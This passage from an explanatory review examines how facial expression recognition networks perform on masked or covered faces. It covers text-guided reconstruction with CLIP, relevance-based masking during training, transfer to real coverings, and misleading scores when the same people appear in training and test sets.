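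TeCoRe also receives CLIP's descriptions of phrases such as "a photo of a happy face", with one set for each of the seven expressions. It receives all seven sets for every face, and nothing in the input marks the correct one. Another term in the training objective pulls the description of each face towards the phrases for its correct label.

| Accuracy on RAF-DB's covered faces, mean of three runs (%) | |
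|---|---|
| CLIP with a simple classifier | 89.8 |
| With rebuilding, no text | 90.6 |
| With rebuilding and random vectors instead of text | 90.9 |
| With rebuilding and text | 91.4 |

The random vectors contain no words, yet they provide more than a third of the gain from text. The remaining half a point may come from the meaning of the phrases, but results varied by about that much between runs.

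CLIP contributes far more than the add-on. With only a simple classifier on top, it already beats Zhao and colleagues' network by more than 2 points on the same 734 faces. A smaller version of CLIP working on smaller pictures scored 84.8%, so size and resolution matter. The large version also needs about 100 times as much computation per face as a ResNet-18. Seo and Ko give no accuracy for uncovered faces as a whole, so any loss there is unknown. TeCoRe did lower accuracy from 89.7% to 83.8% on 39 pictures in which the edge of the frame cuts off part of the face, apparently because the add-on tried to repair faces that had nothing in front of them.

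Seo and Ko also sorted the benchmark's 734 faces by what covers them, and the counts affect how to read every score on it. The largest group, 193 pictures, shows ordinary eyeglasses, which hide very little. Another 34 pictures have no visible covering. Only 52 show sunglasses, and five show a mask or cloth, so a network could fail on all five and lose less than 1 point on the benchmark. On sunglasses, TeCoRe raised accuracy from 88.5% to 91.0%, or by about one face. On masks, the simple classifier got all five right, and TeCoRe missed one in one of its three runs.

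When TeCoRe is wrong, it tends to label the face "neutral", as people often do with masked faces. All three runs misclassified 41 of the faces, and 21 of those errors were "neutral".

### Using relevance maps to guide training

Relevance can also help decide which parts of a face to hide during training. Schiller, Huber and colleagues (2020), in *Relevance-Based Data Masking*, first trained a large network on AffectNet. They ran it on the FERPlus pictures and used a form of layer-wise relevance propagation to score every pixel. Then they blacked out some pixels and trained a much smaller network on the masked pictures.

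Schiller and colleagues tried three rules for hiding parts of the training pictures. One hid the most relevant tenth of the pixels, one hid all pixels of below-average relevance, and one kept only as much around the most relevant points as a person would take in when looking at them. The altered pictures sped up early learning, but a network that continued to train on them eventually did worse than one trained on whole pictures. The team therefore switched to whole pictures after nine passes through the data, which kept the early advantage and gave a slightly better final result.

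Hiding the most relevant pixels first worked best, which surprised Schiller and colleagues. They suggest that the black patches outlined the eyes and mouth and so made them stand out, much as a fitted mask may outline the jaw. Or the small network may have learned to use the rest of the face. Only the second effect would make the network more robust on masked faces, but they tested it only on unaltered pictures, so their experiment can't distinguish the two explanations.

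The ranking of the three rules is also uncertain. In three runs with identical settings before the main experiment, one began to learn after 0.8 million steps and another after 3.5 million. Schiller and colleagues then removed the sources of randomness so that each run would repeat exactly. But each result still comes from a single run, and a different random start might have ranked a different rule first.

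The choice of regions to cover during training can affect accuracy. When Zhao and colleagues used all their types of covering equally often, instead of favoring the mouth and eyes, accuracy fell by 0.9 points on real coverings and 0.7 under the rectangle. Using relevance to adapt their fixed percentages to the network could improve on their method, for instance by hiding the mouth more often when A(¬mouth) is low. To be worth the extra calculation, this would have to beat the fixed percentages on covered faces.

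### New coverings and new people

A network trained on black rectangles may not work on a mask with folds and a pattern. To check this, Zhao and colleagues pasted pictures of real objects onto the RAF-DB test faces. None of their networks had trained on these objects.

| Accuracy, mean of five runs (%) | First stage | Third stage with the teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Glasses | 86.1 | 88.5 |
| Mask | 64.6 | 69.4 |
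| Scarf | 65.9 | 72.8 |
| Cup | 83.1 | 86.3 |
| Phone | 86.9 | 88.9 |

Training on faces covered by rectangles improved accuracy for every object. With masks, the gain was almost 5 points, a little over half of the gain with the rectangle. Accuracy was still more than 20 points lower than on uncovered faces, which means that much of the loss remains when the network has not been trained on the mask. The test used only two pictures of masks, and other designs could give different results.

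The first-stage network had not trained on deliberately covered faces, yet the pasted masks removed only about half of its accuracy above the level of always answering "happy", compared with 80 to 90% in the earlier experiments. The small erased areas in its training pictures or its earlier training on face recognition may have helped, or the masks may have been easier. A forecast based on the older networks would have greatly overestimated the loss.

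Zhao and colleagues also tested the RAF-DB networks on FED-RO, a separate set of 400 photographs of people with real coverings, including sunglasses, medical masks, hands and hair. Accuracy rose from 63.0% after the first stage to 68.3% after the third, or 21 more photographs classified correctly, based on a single run of each stage. This is better evidence of transfer than the RAF-DB results because both the coverings and the source of the pictures were new. Most of the people were probably new too, but the photographs have no identity labels, so this can't be confirmed.

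Test scores can be very misleading when the same people appear in the training and test pictures. In an experiment with four types of drawn mask, the best network scored 97.8% on the JAFFE dataset when it had trained on other pictures of the same people, and 74.2% when the people were new. On the UIBVFED dataset, the best scores were 73.7% and 59.6%. These gaps of 24 and 14 points are larger than almost any gain from a special method for covered faces.

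The problem is especially severe with JAFFE, which has 213 pictures of ten women. That is about three pictures of each woman for each expression, so a test picture may closely resemble one in the training set. Accuracy would also drop on new people with uncovered faces, so the drop doesn't measure the effect of masks. But a score of 98% on masked faces is weak evidence of how a network will perform on people it wasn't trained on.

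Separating the two effects would require photographs of new people with and without real coverings, and such photographs are scarce. *PLGSA-Transformer* (2026), a paper on identifying masked people, describes collections showing the same person with and without a mask as exceedingly rare. Pictures of one person in several coverings are even scarcer.
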